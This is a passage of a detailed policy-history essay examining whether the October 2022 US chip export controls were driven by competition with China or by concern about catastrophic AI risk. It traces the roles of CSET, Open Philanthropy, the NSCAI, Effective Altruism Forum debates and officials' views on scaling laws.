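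Other evidence makes AI the likelier target. In a press release on the day of the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security recalled its recent restrictions on individual companies and described the chips concerned as "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". Rasser and Wolf (2022) stated in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the government restricted these chips because of their importance for deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Martijn Rasser worked at CNAS, and Wolf by then had a fellowship at CSET.

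### Supercomputers and chip factories

BIS also had a separate control for supercomputers, so it is less likely to have designed the chip threshold mainly with weapons simulation in mind. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is the volume of racks six and a half feet high filling 6,400 square feet of floor. About 5,100 A100s in their fastest 64-bit mode would reach the 64-bit threshold.

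An exporter who knows that a chip will go into such a machine in China needs a licence even if the chip falls far short of 4,800. This control covers many ordinary processors that the chip threshold does not, and it is based on performance at the precision scientists use. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows, and the Xeon affair had shown how easily a shell company can hide the real customer. BIS thus had a military reason to want a general restriction on chips as well. But if simulation had been its main worry, it would probably have set the general threshold by 64-bit performance too.

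The limits on factories are broader again. Exporters need a licence for any goods under BIS's authority if they know that the goods will help to develop or produce chips at a factory in China that makes any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors built in three dimensions
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

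The limit on logic chips would keep China from making its own substitutes for the A100. Rasser and Wolf explained that three-dimensional transistors let manufacturers keep packing more computing power into a chip, and that without them China would be worse placed to train advanced AI models, build supercomputers and develop weapons. The limit on flash memory is harder to explain as an AI measure. Flash memory is the ordinary storage in phones and laptops, and according to Allen, one of the factories at risk belonged to YMTC, which Apple had been considering as an iPhone supplier. BIS justified the memory limits by saying that advanced memory has significant military and intelligence uses. The limits also match Sullivan's speech, in which he named memory chips alongside logic chips as technologies where the United States needed the largest possible lead.

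All this suggests that AI was the main target of the chip threshold but only one target of the whole rule, since only one paragraph of the preamble is about AI. This is weak evidence about motive, because people with any of the four motives would have reason to pick out AI chips.

Allen took the controls as a sign that the administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". In his summary, the administration was telling China that AI was the future and that China could not come along. He also reported that officials intended to keep the thresholds fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind every year. That intention is close to the race motive. It would also suit someone who wanted to limit how many countries had very powerful AI, but Allen didn't attribute any such reasoning to the government.

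### What a rule against catastrophe might have included

If the officials who wrote the rule had mainly feared AI that could cause mass harm in anyone's hands, they would probably still have restricted AI chips for China, but they would also have had reasons to go further. The table lists four measures they might have considered.

| Possible measure | Would the competition motive also support it? | October 2022 rule |
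|---|---|---|
| Licences to export the weights of powerful AI models | Yes, for China | Absent |
| Limits on renting out AI chips over the internet | Yes, for Chinese customers | Absent |
| Licences for AI chips in most countries | Only to stop the chips from reaching China or another rival | Absent |
| Safety or security conditions on whoever buys the chips | Only against theft or resale | Absent |

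The rule's most obvious omission is model weights. BIS can control software and technology as well as physical goods, but the software and technology it restricted in this rule are for designing and making chips, computers and equipment. A company could have sent a trained model to China without needing a licence under the new chip controls. BIS did not try to control weights until 2025. The omission counts against catastrophic-risk concern as a motive, but it also counts against a wish to keep China behind in AI, because an official who wanted that would have had a reason to keep American models from China. Perhaps nobody involved thought of models as something one could export.

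The same goes for cloud computing, in which customers use chips in somebody else's data centre. Rasser and Wolf pointed out that neither the United States nor its allies prohibited companies from providing advanced cloud computing to China, unless the provider knew that the service was specifically for developing weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese developer who could not import an A100 could therefore rent one abroad. BIS's power to prevent this was less certain than its power over goods and software, since no chip crosses a border when someone rents it. This gap should have concerned both people focused on competition with China and people worried about AI risk.

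The countries the rule covered are better evidence of its motives. Apart from the older anti-terrorism controls, the new licence requirement for AI chips applied only to China. A buyer in most other countries could still order thousands of A100s without telling BIS what they were for. BIS was able to set different limits for different countries, since the same rule put much weaker chips, starting at 8 trillion operations per second, under the anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. Anyone who feared that a careless company or a violent group might train a dangerous model would have wanted at least to know where large numbers of chips were going.

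One provision applies to exports worldwide, but it is also about China. BIS required a licence to send certain technology for making advanced chips out of China if a company based there had developed it. Its reason was that chips designed by Chinese companies and made in foreign factories had reached the Chinese military. Allen wanted BIS to look beyond China's borders for a similar reason. He complained that the rule did not stop Chinese cloud companies from buying chips for data centres in, say, India. He did not suggest that anyone in India might do something dangerous with the chips, but warned that the companies might order more than they needed and smuggle the surplus back to China.

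The rule also does not require safeguards. BIS said it would judge applications for factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case, considering the level of the technology, the customers and the company's plans for complying with the rules. It could have asked large buyers of AI chips elsewhere to secure their data centres or to say what models they intended to train. Such conditions would have been unusual, but many of the rule's other provisions were unusual too.

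The omissions might have been provisional. BIS wrote the rule in a hurry and asked the public whether the chip controls should have a broader or different scope. A hurried agency with several worries would probably address the most urgent one first. In that case, though, the most urgent worry was China, and any fear of AI itself was too weak to affect the first version.

### How much the wording can tell us

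The rule does not address safety practices at American AI developers, but this is weak evidence that AI risk concern played no part in it, because export law does not govern what those developers do with chips in the United States. The comparison above therefore uses only foreign sales and foreign access.

Export law does apply inside the United States in one case. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen working in its American office, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements for chips and equipment. But the technology covered by this exemption is knowledge of how to make those products, so the exemption has little bearing on whether anyone feared AI.

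A more serious objection is that agencies give the reasons their statutes allow, whatever their officials privately think. The rule itself is good evidence of this. The quotation about China doubling its nuclear stockpile comes from the part of the preamble on chipmaking, where BIS was also explaining why American citizens and companies needed a licence to help Chinese factories. BIS could regulate what people do, as opposed to what they ship, only for certain activities, including work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. So it had to argue that helping a factory make advanced chips could amount to helping with such weapons. Rasser and Wolf described this reasoning and doubted that allies would stretch their own laws so far. Officials may have been sincerely alarmed by China's nuclear build-up, but they would have needed to mention weapons of mass destruction in any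 case.

Legal convenience also affected what BIS left out. Wolf said the rule was all about emerging and foundational technologies, but BIS deliberately avoided issuing it under the part of the law that uses that name. Doing so would have required BIS to publish a proposal and invite comments first, and Wolf suspected that officials feared companies would rush to ship chips before the rule took effect. He added that at least the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, along with Commerce, review everything BIS publishes. Those other departments would have had a chance to remove any sentence about the dangers of AI before publication.

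For these reasons the preamble is weak evidence of what any individual believed, but it is still some evidence, because the law left room for some concerns about AI. Congress had listed weapons proliferation, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure among the things that export controls may prevent. An official who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a biological weapon could have said so in a sentence, and it would have strengthened the legal case for the rule. BIS wrote at length about weapons of mass destruction but never mentioned this risk. That suggests fear of misuse by terrorists, if anyone involved felt it, was not prominent in October 2022.

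None of the purposes in the Act comes close to covering an accident in which an American company loses control of its own AI system. The risk of China losing control of its systems would have been a strange thing to raise in a rule about military modernisation. An official could therefore have been very worried about loss of control and still had no reason to mention it in the preamble.

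## Whether people worried about AI risk brought the controls about

Officials may have had reasons for the October 2022 rule that they left out of its text. Several of the officials who prepared it came from CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy launched with a grant for reducing risks from AI. Critics have built an argument on this connection, and it has five steps:

1. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET because it was worried about AI.
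2. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET's researchers proposed export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.
3. Several of those researchers joined the White House in 2021.
4. Once there, they drove the policy.
5. The controls therefore owe something to concern about AI risk.

Most of this is true. But the conclusion follows only if the people who went to the White House brought the foundation's worry with them, and when they wrote about chips they gave other reasons.

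### Jacobin and the Washington Examiner

The writer Jacob Davis has made the argument three times, more boldly each time. He directs it at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest dangers. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists key players in Biden's decision. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025) said CSET's network had apparently originated them, and named two more CSET researchers, Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt, who had become advisers at the Commerce Department.

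The public documents Davis relied on are good evidence that people from CSET helped to shape the policy, but much weaker evidence that fear of AI motivated them. According to the 2024 article, senior White House figures had written and spoken at length while at CSET about using export rules to slow China's AI progress relative to America's. That is the competition motive or the race motive. The 2023 article did mention existential risk, but it located the danger in advanced AI "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". Someone with that worry alone would be content if only American companies could build the technology.

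The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, has also covered this network. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people in technology policy and places them in government. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and two of its leaders had worked at CSET. One Horizon fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another worked at BIS, where he studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology.

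The BIS fellow's project is the clearest evidence in either publication that someone inside the government connected export controls with catastrophic misuse. But the Washington Examiner did not link him to the October 2022 rule. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct its fellows' work. A person close to the institute said the fellows were divided over both export controls and effective altruism. By October 2023, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was running the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government. The article also reported that he told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Given the date, he presumably meant the October 2023 rule.

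### What Open Philanthropy paid for

After its founding grant of $55 million, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants come to almost $102 million. The Washington Examiner put the total for the same period at $97 million and described CSET as almost entirely dependent on the foundation. By August 2021 the researchers in question had left for the government, so at most $63 million can have supported their work at CSET. They also had support from the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $2 million to CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, directed by Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser.

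Concern about AI risk almost certainly motivated CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy praised Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and CSET's first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had come from the foundation's staff. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made CSET one of four organisations it recommended for safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum. But much of the founding team had a conventional national security background. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in the part of the CIA that studies public sources, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber operations at the Pentagon.

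The foundation did not mention export controls when it explained the grant. It worried that CSET might draw the government's attention to AI too early and cause premature regulation, though it trusted CSET to be careful. So the grant was not meant to buy chip policy, and the claim that the foundation got what it paid for conflicts with the reasons it gave.

CSET was nevertheless interested in chip policy from the start. Matheny wrote to the Commerce Department about export controls on 10 January 2019, the same month as the grant. So CSET's founders probably brought the idea of controlling chipmaking equipment with them, and the foundation paid for people to develop and promote it.

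### What CSET's researchers proposed

The department had asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, advised it to control the equipment for making AI chips but not the chips themselves. If the United States stopped selling chips, he argued, other countries would learn to make their own. He cited the ban on Intel's Xeon processors, after which China used its own processors to build the TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Equipment is different because the machines are large, fragile and extremely hard to copy, and only a few firms in democratic countries make them.

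Carrick Flynn expanded the letter into a longer paper, keeping some of the wording nearly identical. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, added that controls on AI chips might work once equipment controls were in place, because China could then no longer replace the chips it had lost. This condition later became important. Meanwhile, Saif Khan was working out which machines to restrict. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography equipment, sold only by Dutch and Japanese companies, as a key constraint on China.

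Khan and Flynn then wrote *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which estimated that equipment controls would reduce China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent if advanced chips are given more weight. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could then decide which Chinese customers got advanced chips. Khan and Flynn wanted these countries to keep selling chips for peaceful commercial uses but refuse the army and the surveillance agencies. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended the same combination.

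Buchanan was more interested in why chips mattered for AI. In a 2020 article for Foreign Affairs, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he described an "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, and complained that policymakers neglected computing power. According to Davis's summary, Buchanan advised the United States to invest in making chips at home and to restrict their export.

| Work | Advice on AI chips for China | Motive it argues from |
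|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Keep selling, with narrow exceptions | Competition, chiefly over the lead in AI |
| Khan, December 2019 | Keep China from making its own | Competition, chiefly over the lead in AI |
| Flynn, February 2020 | No broad controls until equipment controls are in place | Competition, with human rights |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Sell for peaceful commercial use only | Competition: weapons, surveillance and leverage over China |
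| *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, summer 2020 | Restrict exports | Competition over AI, close to the race motive |

None of these works bases its argument on fear of catastrophic misuse by anyone, or of losing control of AI. Matheny and Flynn both warned of "substantial" security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, which could be a sign of the race motive. But Flynn wrote that a trained AI system could complete only "very narrow tasks". That was a fair description of most AI in early 2020, but a strange choice if he wanted officials to prepare for technology on the scale of the industrial revolution.

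Flynn mentioned that OpenAI had held back a trained language model, GPT-2, the year before because it feared what people might do with it, but only to show how angry AI researchers become when someone restricts their work. Matheny had also considered whether BIS could control the parts of an AI system that are not hardware, including "parameter weights", but thought such controls impractical. He later worked in the White House, and his view may help to explain why the October 2022 rule left model weights out.

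Of CSET's chip papers, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* comes closest to making a safety argument. It held that democracies could ensure that people develop and use advanced technologies "safely and ethically" by controlling chip production. "Safely" might refer to accidents, but the paper uses the word without explaining what could go wrong.

Think tanks write to persuade, and Matheny was writing to an agency that had asked about national security. He may have left out his deeper worries because they would not have helped. But CSET was much freer than BIS, because no statute limited the reasons it could give. It also published on AI safety elsewhere, and in a paper on relations between the great powers it warned that talk of an "AI arms race" could make the dangers worse. CSET's chip researchers could have discussed accidents and arms races too, and their funder would have been sympathetic.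 Open Philanthropy had hoped that CSET would end policymakers' preoccupation with technological superiority, but the chip papers were mostly about how to keep that superiority.

### From CSET to the White House

The Wire China reported that by 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and their CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration, along with other CSET alumni. They worked at the National Security Council and in the White House science office. Matheny left in June 2022, after Biden had approved the plan but before BIS issued the rule.

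The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny brought Buchanan to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and similar bodies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. So the documents are evidence of a personal connection, but they do not show that Open Philanthropy was paying for a White House adviser.

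The article's main theme is a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and in a 2025 letter Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls. If Buchanan had been serving that investment, the controls would owe something to commercial interest, which is different from concern about AI risk. Even the evidence for a commercial motive is weak, since Anthropic sent the letter after the controls were already in place. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

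Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all the ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also said that he had spent his career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology "safe, secure, and trustworthy". He was denying that donors directed him, not that he cared about safety. However, he put staying ahead of China first, and he was speaking in 2026, when an AI adviser would be expected to mention both goals.

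The officials' ties to the movement also varied widely. Matheny had close ties, having worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. According to his CSET biography, Khan had two physics degrees and had spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, partly at Hewlett-Packard. Flynn later ran for Congress as an open longtermist, but The Wire China did not name him among those who joined the administration. A job at CSET is therefore poor evidence that someone was afraid of AI, though people can be afraid of it without belonging to any movement.

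### Who drove the policy

There is strong evidence that CSET alumni designed the controls. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who secured the cooperation of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Semafor has called Buchanan a key architect too. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan credited a small group that included himself, Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins.

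But they did not have the power to decide. Someone senior told them to start on equipment controls during the presidential transition, before they had any official standing. Sullivan backed them and Biden approved the result. Biden asked for narrow controls, using metaphors such as a scalpel. But four people who knew of his instructions said he was more aggressive about technological competition with China in general, and told his staff to "go for the jugular". At a Christmas party in 2021, when Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States, which was preparing to use the foreign direct product rule against China, should not use it against Russia too. It did so two months later. Sullivan evidently saw the rule as useful against rivals in general, whether or not AI was involved.

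McGuire had instead come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), where he led research. Congress created the commission in 2018 to study how AI could strengthen national security. Its final report in March 2021 recommended that the United States and its allies use controls to protect their advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment", as the law firm MassPoint quoted it. The commission argued that AI would drive innovation, and that the country with the most productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. Gregory Allen told The Wire China that the NSCAI and CSET were the two most influential institutions outside the government in developing such policies.

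CSET and the NSCAI both proposed a stricter version of what officials had been doing for years. The commission wanted to turn a "longstanding regulatory practice" of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind into official policy, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. An NSCAI official added that the main way to protect the American position was "to run faster" than China. Flynn had also observed that governments already controlled some chipmaking equipment and usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind.

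The NSCAI is only a partly independent source, because Matheny was one of its commissioners. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has also spoken about existential risk from AI. Davis counted him among the longtermists, but readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* that many people have spoken about the risk without being longtermists. There is some support for their objection in the commission's report. A commenter called aogara complained on the same site, under a post by poppinfresh (2022), *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, that the report had left out existential risk. He was more hopeful about the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, because it had cited Karnofsky's writing on transformative AI. Sullivan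 gave his speech on keeping as large a lead as possible to that group, so he at least had contact with people familiar with the ideas of those worried about AI.

People without CSET's history wanted similar policies. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch over ASML's machines, and Khan and Flynn praised the resulting Dutch decision as a "commendable start". In the same month as their paper, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) cited the chip industry in arguing that democracies needed a new approach to high-end technology exports. CNAS is an imperfect comparison, because aogara named it and CSET as the two leading think tanks that cared about existential risk from AI. Estevez, who issued the rule, was a Pentagon veteran.

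So many people wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment that the United States would probably have adopted them even if Open Philanthropy had never funded CSET. This is less clear for the ban on AI chips. CSET's early papers had advised against a broad ban, at least until equipment controls were working, and the NSCAI had also concentrated on equipment. The chip ban took shape after the CSET group had entered the government, and The Wire China described it as an extension of the equipment plan. The officials imposed both controls together, which met most of Flynn's condition because China would lose access to the chips and to the means of replacing them at the same time.

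If CSET's alumni changed the outcome, they most likely did so by adding the chips that train AI to the controls. Through them, Open Philanthropy's money may have contributed to the part of the rule that is most about AI. The controls would then owe something to AI risk concern, but indirectly, because the concern helped put capable people in a position to act and may have had no part in why they acted. How much the controls owe to it depends on what these officials believed about computing power by 2021.

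### The catastrophic-risk case for chip controls

Some of the officials might still have privately favoured the controls because they feared a catastrophe. There is a serious case for controls on those grounds. If chip controls hold back the nearest foreign competitors, the leading developers can stop to fix a problem without losing their lead. Fewer developers would also be able to make a disastrous mistake, and fewer would have to sign any agreement to slow down.

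The rest of the case is that a government could in principle control who trains the most powerful models, and under what conditions, if it knew where the best chips were. People can't copy chips the way they copy data and algorithms, and very few companies can make them. For these reasons, CNAS (2023) described AI hardware as a "key lever for AI governance". Matheny had drawn on the same facts in his letter four years earlier, but to explain how democracies could stay ahead.

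A lead makes the world safer only if the leaders use it for safety, so much of the dispute is about whether American developers would. In the 2022 Forum discussion, aogara preferred them to Chinese developers because OpenAI and DeepMind were openly concerned about existential risk and had invested in reducing it, whereas he knew of no major group in China that was. Another commenter, ofer, questioned this. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published principles that called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Aogara might have replied that publishing principles takes little commitment, but the same could be said of American companies' statements.

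### The case against, from the same community

Some people who share the fear of catastrophe have opposed the controls. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought China would conclude from them that Washington considered AI central to future military power and believed itself to be in an arms race. He could think of few better ways to make China invest more in AI. If he was right, the controls might shorten the time for safety work instead of extending it, because American developers would face a more determined rival.

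A second objection is that the controls give up leverage. China depended on American chips, and the United States might one day have used that dependence to insist on safety standards. But as aogara pointed out, it can't threaten to cut off the supply once it has done so. Matheny gave a similar reason in 2019 for continuing to sell chips, writing that America's place in the supply chain "preserves options for future influence". CNAS said that if the controls block harmless commercial sales, foreign competitors may grow and American firms may lose their dominance, which would weaken that leverage. It added that developers could still get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power.

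The controls could also increase other dangers. poppinfresh observed that when two countries trade less in critical goods, each has less to lose from a conflict, and that hostility over chips might harm cooperation on pandemics and climate change. But he also noted that some scholars think war is most likely when a rising power overtakes an established one, so controls that postpone that moment might make war less likely. He did not claim to know which effect was larger.

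The two sides agree on most of the facts about chips but disagree about how China would respond and whether a few more years would be worth more than a better relationship. Aogara thought the answer depended on when powerful AI would arrive. Someone who expects it soon will care most about delaying China, while someone who expects it much later should care more about keeping influence.

The case against racing was in print by January 2019, when Open Philanthropy explained the CSET grant. Its explanation drew on an earlier report, *Technology Roulette*, by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. The risk-based case for chip controls is harder to date, but it was in print by mid-October 2022, when commenters on the Forum argued that slower Chinese progress and fewer competitors would be good for safety. They wrote as though their readers already knew the reasoning, so it had probably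 been circulating for some time. The argument about hardware as a lever was in print by October 2023, when CNAS made it.

Researchers on AI governance had been discussing export controls for longer. In August 2019, *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe 2019) began by asking how the United States could keep its technological leadership, much as CSET's authors did. By March 2021 the two groups were working together on *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al. 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI, written for a centre at the Future of Humanity Institute. Khan was one of its authors, and Matheny and Flynn commented on it, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy.

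The people who proposed chip controls knew people who worried about catastrophe and had read their work. Khan and Matheny had very likely heard the risk-based case before October 2022. They could equally have heard the case against from the foundation that funded them, and neither case appears in what they published about chips.

### How the Effective Altruism Forum received the rule

If the movement had campaigned for the controls, one might expect its members to have celebrated the rule. In the title of a post on 14 October 2022, a week after the rule, poppinfresh asked what its effects on existential risk would be. He relied mostly on Gregory Allen's analysis to explain the rule, as someone who had learned of it from the news would. He listed his uncertainties about China's progress, the likelihood of conflict, and cooperation on other risks. He wrote that the strength of the policy had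 surprised him, and that he was sure the effective altruists whose work it affected already knew about it.

Wei Dai, a well-known writer on AI risk, replied that he was "impressed and surprised" that "someone or some group" had thought so carefully about how to hurt China's AI and chip industries without doing wider damage. He evidently did not know who was responsible. Another commenter called the rule "largely noise at best" in the long run, arguing that whether anyone can control powerful AI matters more than which country builds it. Thomas Kwa answered that the number of competitors and the care they take must affect whether anyone can control it. Nobody in the discussion claimed credit for the rule.

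Some of them doubted that concern about AI risk had anything to do with the controls. The post quoted Allen's remark that the administration believed the hype about AI's transformative potential, and said the sentiment would feel familiar to readers of the Forum. Charles He objected that the government was very unlikely to have acted even partly out of concern about transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. He wrote that nearly everyone believes AI is the future, including companies that use it to buy and sell houses. Aogara thought American policymakers were becoming more receptive to arguments about existential risk, but did not think that Biden himself cared about it.

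Officials who had worked on the rule would have had good reason to stay out of a public discussion, so we can't tell from the thread what Khan or Buchanan privately thought. Charles He was guessing about the government's motives, as was Davis, who later took the opposite view. But it is hard to believe that the movement as a whole had pushed for the policy when its members were now asking one another whether to welcome it.

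## What officials believed about computing power and powerful AI

The officials who came from CSET and the NSCAI probably made their biggest difference by adding AI chips to a plan for export controls on chipmaking equipment. Three people at the centre of that work, Chris McGuire, Ben Buchanan and Jake Sullivan, have all since said that in 2021 and 2022 they believed computing power, or compute, would largely decide who led in AI. McGuire and Buchanan trace the belief to "scaling laws", the measured patterns by which AI models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow.

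### From the scaling laws to chips

The best-known scaling laws come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's "loss", a measure of error that is high when a model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. For a model of the best size for its computing budget, with plenty of data, they found that

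loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). A model that typically gave the right next word (or part of a word) a probability of 5 percent would then give it about 7 percent. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by only about 3 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similarly diminishing returns from enlarging the model or its dataset.

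The returns to more compute were small but very regular. The relationship held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it ending, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. The model's design mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. A developer with enough money could therefore buy a predictable improvement without waiting for a new idea.

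Compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Kaplan and colleagues measured it in petaflop-days, each of which would take one A100 just over three days at its top advertised speed. Chips are much easier to keep from a rival than data or algorithms, so they are the obvious thing to control if compute drives progress in AI.

This reasoning also undermined the old policy of keeping China a couple of generations behind. If total compute is what counts, a buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former officials for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), give this as the reason the administration decided to seek the largest possible lead. Sullivan's September 2022 speech did not depend on a forecast of transformative AI, but he has since explained it in a similar way. In The Wire China's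 *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that officials already had "conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that a lead in compute would help the United States keep its lead in AI.

The small exponent weakens the case for the policy, though. By the formula, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12 percent higher. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the White House team assumed an "exponential correlation" between computing power and AI capabilities over time, so that small measures taken early would have large effects later. Kaplan and colleagues had instead found that each further gain requires far more compute than the last. McGuire's version, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, is easier to defend. He said the controls were always meant to hurt more over time, because the best models would need more and more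 chips.

For that to work, developers had to keep spending much more on compute, and small reductions in loss had to keep producing valuable new abilities. The formula guarantees neither, since it predicts a model's loss, not its abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, gave Buchanan some evidence on the second. So the scaling laws could support a chip policy only when combined with a forecast about powerful AI, and the officials had to supply part of that forecast themselves.

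### How the decision was made

Work on chipmaking equipment began during the presidential transition, and by the summer of 2021 the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) had set out their approach in a strategy paper. The NSC's Principals Committee, made up of the heads of the main departments, approved it. McGuire, Tarun Chhabra and the NSC's economics staff worked out where the United States could block the supply chain and which legal powers it could use. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC also drew on informal contacts with the leading AI companies. Worries about AI safety could have reached the White House that way, but Chivvis and Hsia do not report what the companies said.

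A first plan was ready by late 2021, but the departments disagreed about how far to go. The Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy sided with the NSC. The Treasury, and to a lesser extent Commerce, wanted milder controls. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and thought that dependence would give Washington more leverage in negotiations over AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics of the controls later made a similar argument about leverage over safety standards. In this account of the debate, the Treasury was the department most opposed to strict controls and made the argument closest to that of these critics, although its officials may have been thinking mainly of trade.

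Biden supported the NSC. Chivvis and Hsia report that he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The Wire China reports that he had approved the plan by early 2022, whereas Chivvis and Hsia write that the debate and industry lobbying slowed a final decision. Both accounts can be right if Biden approved the plan in principle and the departments kept arguing about what it should restrict.

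He also told his staff to keep the controls narrow. Buchanan has described his own view as "always maximalist", so the rule was probably milder than some of its designers wanted. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said officials held back because they feared Chinese retaliation, wanted to avoid restricting ordinary commercial goods, and had to persuade allies, companies and a divided government.

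By the autumn of 2022, the reasons for acting were mostly practical. The H100 was coming, talks with allies were slow, and China had held exercises around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". In October, the month the rule came out, Estevez, the head of BIS, said that the rule had been ready and that the government had decided to go ahead alone to show allies it was willing to bear some of the cost. These reasons are enough to explain the date without any warning about AI. A belief in scaling may still have contributed indirectly, by giving officials a reason to care so much about one new chip.

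### What McGuire, Buchanan and Sullivan say they believed

McGuire had worked on nuclear arms control, including negotiations with Russia, before he moved to emerging technology. The interview's host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how he and his colleagues had ranked the risks from AI when ChatGPT appeared. McGuire said that in 2021 and 2022 "we had a theory" that the scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve very quickly and chips would become much more important.

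He then answered the question about risks mostly by describing what the country with the best AI would gain. It could plan military logistics and make battlefield decisions better than human commanders, operate autonomous weapons, and have an advantage in cyber conflict. It would also benefit economically. This is a clear statement of the race motive. Someone who feared AI no matter who had it could have mentioned the same military uses, but would probably have added that they were dangerous in American hands too.

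McGuire also said that his colleagues differed in how confident they were that the scaling laws would hold. Some were certain, while he thought it a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee". They agreed on the policy because they expected it to be worthwhile "no matter what". He explained this only for a world in which AI chips turn out to matter a great deal, where the benefit is obvious, but the argument also has to hold if scaling stops and AI remains a fairly ordinary technology.

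In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he had become convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs and that computing power was the key to it. He considered the scaling-laws paper the strongest technical evidence. But he called the chip controls "a long-overdue policy independent of AGI considerations", meaning that the case for them did not rest on human-level AI. He said that when officials justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the chips before they even considered very powerful AI.

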